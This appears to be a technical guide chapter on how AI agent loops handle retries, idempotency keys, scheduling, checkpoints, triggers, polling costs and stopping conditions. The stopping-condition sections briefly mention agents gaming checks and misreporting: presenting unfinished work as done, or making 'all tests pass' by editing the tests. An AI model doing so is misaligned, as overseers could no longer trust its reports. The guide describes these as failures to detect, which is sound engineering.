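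Services also limit how many requests they accept in a given period, and retrying immediately after reaching the limit makes the problem worse. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports that agents passed 98.75% of episodes with timeouts but only 93.75% with rate limits, and suggests that agents struggle to wait and retry properly. The percentages fit 80 episodes per condition, which would mean 79 passes against 75, too small a difference to show much.

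Either the orchestrator or the model can retry a failed tool call. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent library retries a failed tool up to three times, whereas OpenAI's library turns the failure into a message for the model. If both the orchestrator and the model retry, there can be many more attempts than the developer intended. For example, if the orchestrator makes four attempts per tool call and the model outputs the same call three times, the service receives twelve requests. The paper also cites an experiment with deliberately broken tools in which up to 22.2% of trials had three or more calls to the same tool in a row, though some of those calls may have been sensible retries. Some projects have also shipped retry loops with no limit.

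A larger model doesn't necessarily handle tool faults better. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, inserted faults between agents and MCP servers across 1,350 combinations of conditions. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, though some of this loss was probably unavoidable because most of the faults were permanent. The model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family.

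### Repeating a read and repeating a payment

Reading the ledger entry for INV-1043 twice uses a few more tokens but doesn't change the ledger. But suppose the firm adds a function that refunds customers who have paid an invoice twice, and the orchestrator sends a refund request and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The orchestrator cannot tell whether the service never received the request, in which case it should retry, or issued the refund but the reply was lost, in which case a retry would pay the customer again. If one reply in a hundred is lost after the refund is issued, automatic retries will refund about 100 of every 10,000 customers twice.

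Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Reads are idempotent, and so is setting an invoice's status to "refunded". Sending money is not, unless the service can recognise a repeated request. A unique request key makes this possible:

```
1  key = "refund:" + invoice_id + ":" + payment_id
2  save key in the orchestrator's own records
3  repeat at most 3 times:
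4      reply = send_refund(invoice_id, amount, key)
5      if reply arrived: return reply
6      wait, longer each time
7  ask a person
```

When a request arrives, the service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service stores it, issues the refund and stores the reply under that key. If the key is already there, the service returns the stored reply without issuing another refund. The service has to look up and store the key as one indivisible operation, because otherwise two copies of a request that arrive together could both find it missing.

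The key has to identify the refund rather than the attempt. The code above builds it from the invoice and the duplicate payment, so even a second run on the following day would produce the same key. A fresh random key on each pass through line 4 would give no protection. The label on the tool call is also unsuitable, because if the model outputs the refund again after an error, the new call has a new label. The `id` in an MCP request is unsuitable too, since it serves to match a reply to its request and can change between attempts. In a file-upload example from the Model Context Protocol project, the first attempt has `id` 1 and the second has `id` 2.

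MCP leaves protection against duplicate calls to whoever builds the server. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". This matters more now that the protocol resumes a paused tool by sending the original request again. A draft extension for file transfers protects tools that must not run twice by having the server issue a single-use value. The server marks the value as used before it runs the tool and rejects any later request with the same value. This prevents duplicates, but if the server crashes after marking the value and before running the tool, the tool never runs and the server rejects the retry.

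If a service accepts no keys, the orchestrator can check whether the refund exists before it tries again. This is less reliable than using a key, because some systems take a while to show a change, which *Verified Tool Calls* terms "delayed visibility". The check can miss a refund that has already gone through, and the orchestrator then issues a second one.

Code-based calling needs the same care with retries. In Anthropic's system, a function call inside the program times out if no result arrives within about four minutes, and Claude typically retries it. Anthropic recommends code-based calling for operations that are safe to retry, which would include the ledger lookups but not a refund without a key.

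### Reliability on real servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests how often tool calling works on realistic tasks. Experts wrote 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers, including web search, databases and file storage. Each task offers 6 to 37 tools but needs only 2 to 8 of them, and the prompt never names the ones needed. A second model compares the final answer with a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, and gives half credit for each fact the answer gets partly right. A task passes if the answer earns at least 75% of the available credit.

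In the paper, the best of 20 models passed 82.2% of tasks and the worst passed 40.2%. By late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company behind the test, with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference between them means little.

The pass rate is also lenient in some ways. A task with four facts passes even if the answer misses one completely. Because scoring is based only on the final answer, a run could also save the same file twice and still pass. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model finds and combines information than of how safely it makes changes.

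An automated classifier sorted about 6,900 failures by cause. Malformed arguments accounted for 6.9% of them, the wrong tool for 9.0%, no tool call for 10.5% and poor recovery from errors for 10.3%. The other 63.3% involved mistakes such as misreading the task, combining results wrongly or stopping too early. Forcing output to fit a schema can prevent only a small part of these failures.

In one of Scale AI's sample tasks, the user asks for the abstract of a research paper and the dates of their most successful advertising campaigns. GLM 4.5, an open-weight model, found the paper but looked for the campaigns in a data store that covered only construction companies, and reported that it could find no campaign data. GPT-5 found the campaigns in a Notion database that was also available in the task.

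## Scheduling: what runs next, what runs together and what starts a run

The invoice agent runs one step at a time, although none of its forty ledger lookups depends on the result of another. A response can contain several tool calls, so the model could request all forty lookups together and the orchestrator could run them in parallel. The time saved depends on which tasks must wait for others and how many requests the services accept at once. The developer also has to choose what starts a run, because an assistant that only reacts to messages from people won't act on a payment that arrives overnight.

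### Dependency graphs and the longest path

A dependency graph shows each task as a point, with an arrow from it to every task that needs its result. The arrows never form a loop, because a task cannot depend on its own result, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph. The table describes one, with invented durations, for a customer who may have paid two invoices with a single transfer.

| Task | Duration | Needs | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
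|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the invoice record | 2 s | – | 0 s | 2 s |
| B. Read the scanned invoice (model call) | 6 s | A | 2 s | 8 s |
| C. Query the ledger | 1 s | A | 2 s | 3 s |
| D. Search bank transfers by customer name | 9 s | A | 2 s | 11 s |
| E. Compare the amounts (model call) | 4 s | B, C, D | 11 s | 15 s |
| F. Write the reminder (model call) | 5 s | E | 15 s | 20 s |
| G. Save the draft | 1 s | F | 20 s | 21 s |

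These tasks take 28 seconds if they run one after another. If the orchestrator starts each task as soon as its inputs exist, B, C and D overlap and the job takes 21 seconds. That is the length of the critical path, the longest path through the graph (A–D–E–F–G). Running more tasks in parallel cannot make the job any faster, because each task on that path depends on the one before it.

Speeding up a task helps only if the task is on this path. Reading the scan in one second instead of six saves no time, because the bank search is still running. Cutting the bank search from nine seconds to three saves only three seconds overall, because the path through the scan is then the longest, at 18 seconds.

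Most services also limit how many tasks can run at once. Let *L* be the length of the longest path, *W* the total duration of all tasks and *m* the number of slots. The finishing time *T* then satisfies

max(*L*, *W*/*m*) ≤ *T* ≤ *W*/*m* + *L*(1 − 1/*m*)

The lower bound holds for any schedule, and the upper bound holds if the orchestrator never leaves a slot empty while a task is ready. Under that condition, whenever a slot is empty, every ready task is running, so the longest remaining path is getting shorter. The periods with an empty slot therefore last at most *L* seconds. If they last *I* seconds, they complete at least *I* seconds of work, and the rest runs with every slot full, which takes at most (*W* − *I*)/*m* seconds. The total time is at most *I* + (*W* − *I*)/*m*, and replacing *I* with its largest possible value, *L*, gives the upper bound.

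For forty such customers, *W* is 1,120 seconds. With ten slots, the job takes between 112 and 131 seconds, compared with almost 19 minutes if the tasks run one at a time. A faster bank search would now help mainly by reducing the total work, since the slots are the bottleneck.

A missing arrow between two tasks in the dependency graph can cause errors, because their order may matter even if neither uses the other's output. For example, a ledger query that runs alongside a refund may return the balance from before or after the refund. Reads can usually run together, but a write must run in a set order relative to other reads and writes of the same record.

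### LLMCompiler

The developer can draw a fixed chain's graph in advance, but an agent's graph only emerges during the run. A ReAct agent typically called the model again after every tool result. In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) instead had a model write the graph before any tool ran.

For example, to work out how much Microsoft's market value would have to grow to exceed Apple's, a planning call outputs two searches and a calculation, with the placeholders $1 and $2 in place of the search results. Ordinary code starts both searches at once, replaces the placeholders with the results and then starts the calculation. The code can also start tasks while the model is still writing the rest of the plan, which made the system up to 1.3 times as fast on one test.

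The researchers compared this system, LLMCompiler, with ReAct and with the parallel tool calling that OpenAI had just introduced. The table gives average times with OpenAI's models of the period.

| Test | ReAct | OpenAI's parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two entities (two searches) | 7.1 s | 4.4 s | 4.0 s |
| Recommending a film (eight searches) | 20.5 s | 7.4 s | 5.5 s |
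| Searches followed by arithmetic | 35.9 s | 19.3 s | 16.7 s |

Running eight searches at once made the film task only 3.7 times as fast, partly because the planning call and the final answer still add to the total time. Input token use fell by a larger factor, from about 20,000 per film question with ReAct to 2,800 with LLMCompiler, because ReAct sent the growing transcript again after each search.

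Kim and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to about 9 percentage points, but these partly reflect faults in the models of 2023. The largest gain was with LLaMA-2, which repeated earlier tool calls on about a fifth of the questions when it ran under ReAct. When GPT-3.5 was given a prompt that discouraged repetition and early stopping, ReAct matched LLMCompiler on the two-search test but remained almost five points behind on the film test.

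A system can't plan every task in advance when later tasks depend on earlier results. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and the system has to evaluate one round of partial solutions before it can choose the next. LLMCompiler planned each round separately and took 84 seconds per puzzle, compared with 241 for a sequential search. On a shopping test, it used parallel calls to inspect about ten products at once. With GPT-4, it took longer than ReAct (26.7 seconds against 19.9) but raised the success rate from 35% to 56%.

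Current models no longer need a separate planner for this. When tool calls depend on each other, a model can use the code-based calling described earlier, and the program's variables pass results from one call to the next, as LLMCompiler's placeholders did.

### Scheduling whole runs on shared servers

The model's servers also have a limited number of slots, so each server processes a batch of calls together and holds the rest in a queue. *HexAGenT* (2026), a paper on scheduling for agents, notes that most serving systems schedule each request individually. If they process requests in order of arrival, a short call can wait behind a long one, which engineers call head-of-line blocking. Agents add a second kind of blocking, in which a run with a hundred calls keeps rejoining the queue and delays runs that need only one call.

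*Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) schedules by run rather than by call. In its small example, two long runs and two short ones share a server that can process two calls at a time. Waiting totals 18 units if the server processes calls in order of arrival. The total is still 18 if the server interrupts long calls to let short ones go first, because each new call from a long run gets top priority again. It falls to 12 if the server takes into account how much time each run has already used.

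For a run that makes one call at a time, the rule assigns call *j* the number

*p*(*j*) = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ⱼ₋₁

where each *t* is the processing time of an earlier call in the same run. Calls with the lowest number go first. The invoice agent's eightieth call would therefore wait behind a customer's first question. The rule needs no forecast of a run's length, because a run that has already used a lot of time is unlikely to finish soon. When a run makes parallel calls, Autellix uses the longest chain of processing time seen so far instead of the sum.

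Under this rule alone, a long run could wait indefinitely while new ones keep arriving. Autellix therefore moves a call to the front of the queue when the ratio of its run's waiting time to processing time gets too high. It also sends calls of more than 2,048 tokens to the server that handled the run's earlier calls, because the beginning of the transcript is probably still cached there. Within a run, more than 90% of input tokens were already in the cache.

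Luo and colleagues report 4 to 15 times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, at the same latency, but that version of vLLM did not reuse cached prefixes. Compared with a version that had caching and other optimisations, throughput was at most about twice as high on chat, tool-use and tree-search workloads, which is a better estimate of what scheduling contributes. A user might gain priority by splitting one long run into several new ones, and the prototype has no safeguards against users who modify its client software.

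*Astraea* (2025) includes in its schedule the time a run spends waiting for tools, which Autellix does not try to shorten, because the run's cached data occupies the graphics processor's memory while the model is idle. *Astraea* uses a run's past behaviour and a prediction of its next steps to minimise total completion time. It also proves that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, so practical systems rely on approximate rules. *HexAGenT* schedules calls on servers where some machines read the input and others generate the output, so it has to choose a machine for each part of a call.

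Luo and colleagues built their test workload by sampling public datasets and generating random arrival times. Real coding sessions have long tool runs and human pauses, and Zhu and colleagues offer the sessions they collected as a more realistic benchmark.

### Saved state and resuming after a crash

If a run lasts for hours, the program that started it may stop before the run is finished. The orchestrator therefore saves a checkpoint, a record from which a new process can continue. With the earlier example values, if the invoice agent's computer restarts after step 50, starting over means repeating 2.7 million input tokens, while resuming takes one call of about 105,000 tokens. Microsoft recommends checkpoints for workflows that should not have to start over after a failure partway through.

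An agent's checkpoint can be fairly simple because the model keeps nothing between calls. It needs the transcript, the tool calls in progress, and the number of steps and tokens used. Without those counts, a run resumed after a crash would start counting towards its limits from zero. A workflow's checkpoint also has to record which line of code or branch comes next.

A tool call may be unfinished when the crash happens. The following order of saving shows how far each one got:

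```
1  response = call_model(transcript)
2  save response                      # before acting on it
3  for each tool_call in response:
4      save "started" for tool_call
5      result = run(tool_call)
6      save result                    # before the next model call
```

When the orchestrator restarts, it looks up each tool call in this record:

| Saved record | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
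| Response only | The tool never ran | Run it |
| "Started" and a result | The tool finished | Use the saved result |
| "Started" but no result | Unknown | Depends on the tool |

The last row matters most for side effects, the changes a tool makes outside the transcript. The crash may have come just before or after the refund. Saving at a different point does not remove the problem. If the orchestrator marks the refund as done before sending it, a crash in between means the customer never gets the money, while marking it afterwards means a crash in between can lead to a second refund. The orchestrator can repeat a ledger query, but a refund needs the same precautions as after a lost reply, such as a request key.

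Line 2 prevents a less obvious kind of duplicate. Model output varies between calls, so if the orchestrator discards the response and calls the model again, the new reminder may be worded differently. An email service that detects duplicates by comparing text would then treat it as a second message. A resumed run should therefore reuse saved responses.

After an update on 31 October 2026, OpenAI's Codex app asked users whether to resume interrupted chats after a crash, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. From 10 November, the app resumed chats automatically if they ran locally, had been active in the past 24 hours and belonged to the same account. Automatic resumption is convenient for code edits, but a chat that stopped in the middle of a payment needs the checks above.

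### What starts a run

A resumed run starts because a program has restarted, which is only one of many possible triggers. Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner, in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, describe how the team behind the coding agent Claude Code divides loops into four types:

| Loop | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | Add a button to a web page |
| Goal-based | A person's prompt that sets a goal | Raise a page's quality score to 90 |
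| Time-based | A set interval | Check a code change every five minutes |
| Proactive | An event or schedule, with no person present | Deal with new bug reports every hour |

Some of the four loop types share a trigger. A person starts both turn-based and goal-based loops, though an evaluator can start another pass of a goal-based loop after the first. A schedule can start both time-based and proactive loops. The types differ more clearly in what the person hands over, which Anthropic lists as the check, the stopping condition, the trigger and the prompt. They also end differently, as the next section explains.

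Whether a scheduled run starts can also depend on where the timer runs. Claude Code's `/loop` command runs on the user's computer and stops when the computer is off, while `/schedule` moves the work to the cloud. The invoice firm would need `/schedule` for a check at six every morning, unless someone left a computer on overnight.

An event trigger starts a run when something happens, such as a payment arriving at the bank. It responds faster than a schedule and avoids runs that find nothing to do. But a bank may send the same notice twice if it gets no acknowledgement, so the orchestrator should record each notice's identifier and ignore repeats. Scheduled runs can also duplicate work. If an hourly run takes 70 minutes, the next one starts before it finishes, and both may draft the same reminders. The developer can skip the second run or make it wait.

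Triggers can also restart work that a person has stopped. Before version 0.165.0 of Codex, released in October 2026, queued messages from other agents could restart work that the user had interrupted. An orchestrator should therefore check whether a person has stopped the work before it acts on a queued trigger.

In always-on assistants, the orchestrator also wakes the model on a timer to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people message through chat apps, works this way, and its developers call each wake-up a heartbeat. A heartbeat every half hour means 48 model calls a day. If each call has 20,000 input tokens, the assistant uses 960,000 a day even when nobody asks it for anything.

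Some runs start only when several conditions are met. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a commentary on background agents, describes a routine in leaked Claude Code source that starts a separate agent to tidy stored memories. The code determines both the agent's task and when it starts, which is after 24 hours have passed and five sessions have accumulated.

In a mode that OpenAI is developing for Codex, the model's output would determine both. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* relays a WIRED report that code for this "Persistent mode" had appeared in the public Codex repository. According to the commentary, the mode's instructions tell the model to write down the goal, recent status, completion criteria and next check time before each pause. The model should check active work every one to three minutes, and less often when progress is slow.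 The instructions also state that running persistently does not widen what the user has authorised. In early September 2026, OpenAI's servers did not yet accept the setting, and the company had no plans to release the mode soon.

Leaving the schedule to the model makes token use hard to predict. If the model checks on a task every two minutes for a full day, it makes 720 calls. With a 100,000-token transcript, that is 72 million input tokens. A wake-up also doesn't necessarily justify a message to the user. The commentary cites ProAgentBench, a test based on more than 28,000 real events, in which the best model correctly judged whether to offer help at a given moment only 64.4% of the time.

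### Waiting by polling and by notification

Many of these wake-ups happen only because the agent is waiting for something, such as a test suite or a person's approval. The agent can use polling, checking repeatedly whether the result is ready, or notification, where the run pauses until another program signals that it is.

Suppose a test suite takes 48 minutes and the transcript holds 200,000 tokens. Checking once a minute uses 9.6 million input tokens, while waiting for a notification uses 200,000, for the single call that reads the result. If the gap doubles after every check, the checks come after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 minutes and use 1.2 million tokens, but the agent gets the result 15 minutes late.

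Caching can make the difference in dollars smaller. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, a check that finds the whole transcript in the cache costs 4 cents, so 48 checks cost $1.92, not counting output. If the cache expires while the run waits for a notification, storing the transcript again costs $1.00. Notification is then about two times cheaper, instead of 48.

Ordinary code can also do the polling. A short script checks the test server's status every few seconds without using tokens, and the orchestrator calls the model only when the status changes. This works with services that cannot send notifications. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* reports that even the instructions for Persistent mode tell the model to prefer existing notifications and built-in waiting functions.

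If a notification gets lost, the run waiting for it never continues, so the orchestrator should set a deadline after which it checks the status itself.

### The Codex goal-mode measurement

An analysis by the software firm Relux Works shows how expensive polling can become. Codex has had a goal mode since version 0.128.0, released at the end of April 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex adds a further prompt at the end of a turn and continues until the model judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. A turn here means all the steps before Codex would normally wait for the user.

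*Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by Ivan Oparin and Alexis Grigoryev of Relux Works, examines a session at their firm in which a Codex agent was waiting for other agents it had started. Goal mode launched 173 continuations in 48 minutes, about one every 17 seconds, and each reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. At one reading per continuation, the total is 21 to 81 million input tokens. The session stopped only when the model's provider refused further requests.

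They traced the cause to three features of Codex 0.154. Goal mode started the next turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ended. It counted the agent as waiting only if the model had checked on a live process. Codex enabled its pause tool by default only for GPT-6 Astra, but this session used Muse Spark 1.3. The agent therefore had no efficient way to wait, and each check required a call with the whole transcript.

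OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a safeguard against this kind of spinning. If a continuation makes no tool call, Codex suppresses the next one. But checking on a process is a tool call, so an agent that polls does not trigger the safeguard. The guide also calls continuation "event-driven rather than a simple loop". luna-shi's walkthrough of the source code lists several conditions that Codex checks before continuing, such as whether the user has typed something. However, the event that starts a continuation is the end of the previous turn, which can come long before the result the agent is waiting for.

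Relux Works found the same pattern in its wider archive of 3,808 sessions from July to September 2026. The 52 sessions with goal mode, 1.4% of the total, used half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. An hour of waiting used between 83 and 188 million input tokens. Other users' experience may differ, since the firm analyzed only its own unpublished sessions. People also tend to use goal mode for long jobs, which would have used many tokens even without wasteful polling. The account of the mechanism is stronger evidence because it links to the public source code. About 97.8% of the archive's input tokens came from the cache, so the bill at ordinary prices would be much smaller than the token count suggests.

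Oparin and Grigoryev recommend enabling the pause tool for other models, waiting for all other agents with a single call and giving every goal a budget, but they had not yet tested this at scale. They also suggest that OpenAI add a pause between continuations, as they say Claude Code already does.

OpenAI's release notes for versions 0.165.0 to 0.170.0, published between 27 October and 18 November 2026, list no change to how goal mode waits. They don't cover the ten versions between 0.154 and 0.165, so a fix could have been made in one of those. In *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, a user named newlido asked for a way to suspend a Codex task until a file appears, a command finishes or a deadline passes. The person who replied promised to log the idea as a feature request.

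## How a run ends

A stopping condition is any rule that ends a run, and how it can fail depends on who or what applies it. The goal-mode session that Relux Works analysed ended only because the model's provider refused further requests, which nobody had chosen as the way to end it.

Anthropic describes four types of loop that end in different ways. A turn-based loop ends when the model outputs a statement that the task is complete or a request for more information. A goal-based loop ends when an evaluator accepts the result or the loop reaches a set number of turns. A time-based loop continues until a person cancels it or the work is complete. In a proactive loop, each task ends when it reaches its goal, but the routine that starts the tasks runs until someone turns it off.

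| What decides | What it reads | When it can end the run | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The transcript | After any response | Presents unfinished work as done, or keeps requesting tools |
| An evaluator | Test results, files or the transcript | When the model's output would end the run | Accepts bad work or rejects good work |
| A hard limit | A counter or clock in the orchestrator | Before the next step, or during one | Cuts off useful work |
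| A no-progress detector | Recent tool calls, or the amount of work left | After several steps without a change | Confuses waiting with being stuck, or misses varied repetition |
| A person | Whatever the program displays | At any time | Is not watching |

### When the model requests no more tools

The invoice agent's orchestrator ends the run when a response contains no tool call. The Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, applies nearly the same test. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a response is final if it contains text of the type the developer asked for and no tool calls.

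A check for tool calls covers only the form of the response, so it can end a run before the work is finished. If the model outputs "I will now check the remaining ledger entries" without a tool call, the run ends there. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring a structured answer, such as a record with the number of drafts saved and a list of unresolved invoices, so that a stray sentence counts as malformed output. But the model can still fill in the record with the wrong numbers.

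The model may also keep requesting tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code keeps calling a model as long as the response's finish reason is a tool call, and adds each web search to the message history. The loop has no limit on calls or time. It ends if the model stops requesting searches, but the code doesn't guarantee that it will.

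### What a cap does to the average run

Suppose a run has the same probability *q* of ending at each step. It reaches step *k* + 1 only if it did not end at any of the first *k* steps, which has probability (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of steps:

1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q*

If *q* is 0.2, the average is 5. A cap of *N* steps keeps only the first *N* terms of the sum, so the average becomes

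(1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*)/*q*

With a cap of 25, this is 4.98, almost the same as before.

Suppose 1% of runs are stuck from the start, with *q* = 0, perhaps because the model responds to every failed ledger query with another query. Without a cap, these runs never end, so the average run length is infinite. With a cap of 25, the average is 0.99 × 4.98 + 0.01 × 25, or about 5.2.

| Cap | Normal runs cut off | Average steps, all runs | Share of steps used by stuck runs |
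|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 4.5 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 5.2 | 5% |
| 100 | Almost none | 6.0 | 17% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 15.0 | 67% |
| None | None | Infinite | All |

Stuck runs take a larger share of the tokens than of the steps, because each step sends a longer transcript than the last. In the earlier example, which starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, a normal run uses 65,000 input tokens on average. A stuck run uses 725,000 if it stops at 25 steps and 10.4 million if it stops at 100. With the 100-step cap, the 1% of runs that are stuck use about 62% of all input tokens.

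A run that reaches the cap is not necessarily stuck. With a cap of 25, about 1.4% of runs reach it, and more than a quarter of those would have finished on their own.

Real runs do not have a constant *q*. The invoice agent needs 82 steps for forty invoices, so a cap of 25 would stop every run before it finished. The developer should base the cap on how long successful runs take, with some room for retries. When the size of the job is known at the start, the cap can depend on it. With one tool call per step, *n* invoices need 2*n* + 2 steps, so a cap of 3*n* + 10 would allow 130 steps for forty invoices and 40 for ten.

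### What each hard limit leaves open

A cap on steps does not limit the number of tool calls, since a response that requests forty refunds counts as one step. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for web developers, includes such a cap, *maxIterations*, in its AI library. TanStack warns that one model turn can produce many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate check before each of them.

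A cap on steps does not limit time either, since a single tool call can hang for hours. Each tool therefore needs its own timeout, which the Agents SDK supports. A time limit on the whole run can stop it too early, because time spent waiting for a manager's approval counts toward the limit.

The orchestrator should check token and money limits before each model call, because the length of a response is known only afterwards. For a token limit, it should add the tokens already used, the length of the transcript and the maximum length of the response, and skip the call if the sum exceeds the budget. A money limit works the same way with prices, but the orchestrator should assume that the cache has expired. The cache can expire during a long pause, and the next call could then cost enough to exceed the limit.

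Agents that start other agents need limits on depth and number as well. If every agent can start *b* children and the tree can extend *h* levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is at most

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *bʰ*

If a run starts with one agent and each agent starts five others, down to three levels below the first, the run has 156 agents. With a cap of 25 steps each, they can take 3,900 steps in total without any agent exceeding its cap. A single budget shared by all the agents limits the total directly.

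### Framework defaults

Most libraries for building agents include a cap, but they count different things and do different things when a run reaches it.

LangGraph is LangChain's library for building agent systems as graphs. Its JavaScript version has a default limit of 25 super-steps, according to LangChain. A super-step is one round of execution, in which all the parts of the graph that are ready run in parallel. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* describes a similar scheme for the Agent Framework, where the next super-step starts only when all parts have finished the current one. Forty parallel ledger lookups can fit in one super-step. But if the model call and the tool call are separate parts of the graph, each ordinary step takes two super-steps. The invoice agent would then reach the default limit after about a dozen tool calls, before it had saved any drafts.

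CrewAI, a library for teams of agents, has two published defaults for the maximum number of iterations. CrewAI's *Agents* gives 20, while *Customize Agents* gives 25. A developer who depends on a particular cap should set it explicitly.

Workflows in version 1.2.2 of Microsoft's Agent Framework have a default limit of 100 iterations, according to codehalwell's third-party guide, *Microsoft Agent Framework*. The framework also has a design in which a manager agent assigns work to other agents. Microsoft's sample code for this design sets limits of 10 rounds, 3 stalls and 2 resets, which may not be the defaults.

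| Framework | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | 25 super-steps by default | Raises `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Raises `MaxTurnsExceeded`, or returns an output the developer has specified |
| CrewAI | `max_iter`, 20 or 25 by default; no time limit by default | The agent must give its best answer |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, with a manager | Rounds, stalls and resets | After repeated stalls, the manager can reset and make a new plan |

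An error is hard to overlook, but it can discard finished work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* on LangChain's forum, nirgi reports that partial results are not returned once LangGraph raises its error. A developer describes the same problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* on OpenAI's forum. The developer could not retrieve even the last tool result, and retrying only raised the error again.

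Both libraries offer a way to avoid this. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a graph can track its remaining steps and return its current state before they run out. In the Agents SDK, the developer can supply a function that replaces the error with a message, such as one asking the user to narrow the request.

A forced final answer preserves some of the run's work, but it can hide that the run reached a limit. LangChain's *Max Iterations*, from an early version of the library, uses a prompt designed to make the agent repeat a useless tool call. After two attempts, one setting returned the fixed sentence "Agent stopped due to max iterations." The other made a final model call, which returned "Jester is the tool to use for this question." The second output reads like an ordinary answer, though neither tool call had produced anything useful. It is safer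 for code to record the reason for stopping in a separate field, so that whatever receives the answer does not have to infer it from the text.

### Goal modes

In a goal mode, a response without a tool call no longer ends the run. The orchestrator instead sends the goal and the transcript to an evaluator, which can send the model back to work. A simple version looks like this:

```
1  repeat at most max_turns times:               # hard limit
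2      run the ordinary loop until a response
       contains no tool call                     # one turn
3      verdict, reason = evaluate(goal, transcript)
4      if verdict is "met" or "impossible":
5          return verdict, reason
6      add reason to transcript                  # guides next turn
7  return "turn limit reached"
```

Claude Code's `/goal` command works much like this, except that it does not enforce a turn limit in code. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model evaluates progress and returns a verdict of not yet met, met or impossible. The advantage is that a fresh model judges completion instead of the one that did the work.

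However, this evaluator receives only the conversation and cannot run commands or read files, so a false statement that all tests pass may be enough to end the run. Anthropic recommends a condition with a measurable result and a stated way to prove it, such as a test command that exits without an error. The condition should also state what must not change, because the model could otherwise satisfy "all tests pass" by editing the tests.

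Claude Code also supports Stop hooks, which run after every turn and can use the developer's script as the evaluator. The invoice firm's script could compare the saved drafts with the ledger, which would catch a missing reminder even if the model wrote in its closing message that all of them were ready.

A goal mode needs its own cap because each attempt to finish starts another turn if the evaluator returns "not yet met", and this can repeat indefinitely. The "impossible" verdict prevents this only if the evaluator recognises that the goal is impossible.

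In Claude Code, the user can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether it applies. The turn limit therefore depends on two models' outputs and is not a hard limit. The clause also makes the recorded result ambiguous. If the goal is to write the alphabet, one letter per turn, "or stop after 3 turns", the condition is true after the letter C, and Claude Code can record the goal as achieved even though 23 letters are missing.

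A turn can contain many steps. If each of 20 turns takes 50 steps, the run makes 1,000 model calls. The turn count may also not cover the whole run, because Claude Code restores an active goal after resuming but resets its turn count, timer and token baseline, according to Anthropic.

The risk of an evaluator error accumulates over a run, so it is greatest for hard goals, which take more turns. Suppose each turn has a 20% chance of completing the work, and the evaluator always accepts finished work but wrongly accepts unfinished work 5% of the time. Each turn then has a 20% chance of ending the run correctly and a 4% chance (80% × 5%) of ending it too early, so about one run in six (4/24) ends with unfinished work. If each turn has only a 5% chance of completing the work, almost half of the runs end too early.

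An evaluator may also never run. Claude Code postpones the evaluation while a child agent or background command is still active, so a command that hangs could hold up the goal indefinitely. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the model to check on the work after 30 minutes, an hour later, and two hours after that. After the third prompt, it waits for a person. Versions before 2.1.246 had no limit on these prompts.

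### Detecting a lack of progress

A stuck run often repeats itself long before it reaches a hard limit. Since release 1.15.29, CrewAI stops a task with an error when an agent has called the same tool with the same arguments and received the same result five times. The calls do not have to be consecutive, and cached results also count. Developers cannot change this limit or turn it off.

CrewAI's rule catches the simplest loops with little computation, but it depends on exact matches. If a tool's result includes the current time, no two results are the same and the count never rises. The rule also misses a model that rewords its search each time. And it ends the task of an agent that checks a test suite every minute and gets "still running" five times, even though that agent is working correctly.

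Claude Code instead stops the loop if several turns in a row contain no tool use. It then returns control to the user and leaves the goal set. Like the similar safeguard in Codex, this does not catch an agent that polls.

Microsoft's manager design uses a model to judge progress. The manager checks a progress ledger each round and can reset the team and make a new plan if the work stalls (Microsoft, 2026). The stall limit is the maximum number of rounds without progress. A model can detect that five differently worded searches are all the same idea, which exact matching cannot, but it can also wrongly count activity as progress. The number of resets needs a limit too, because a new plan may fail in the same way as the old one.

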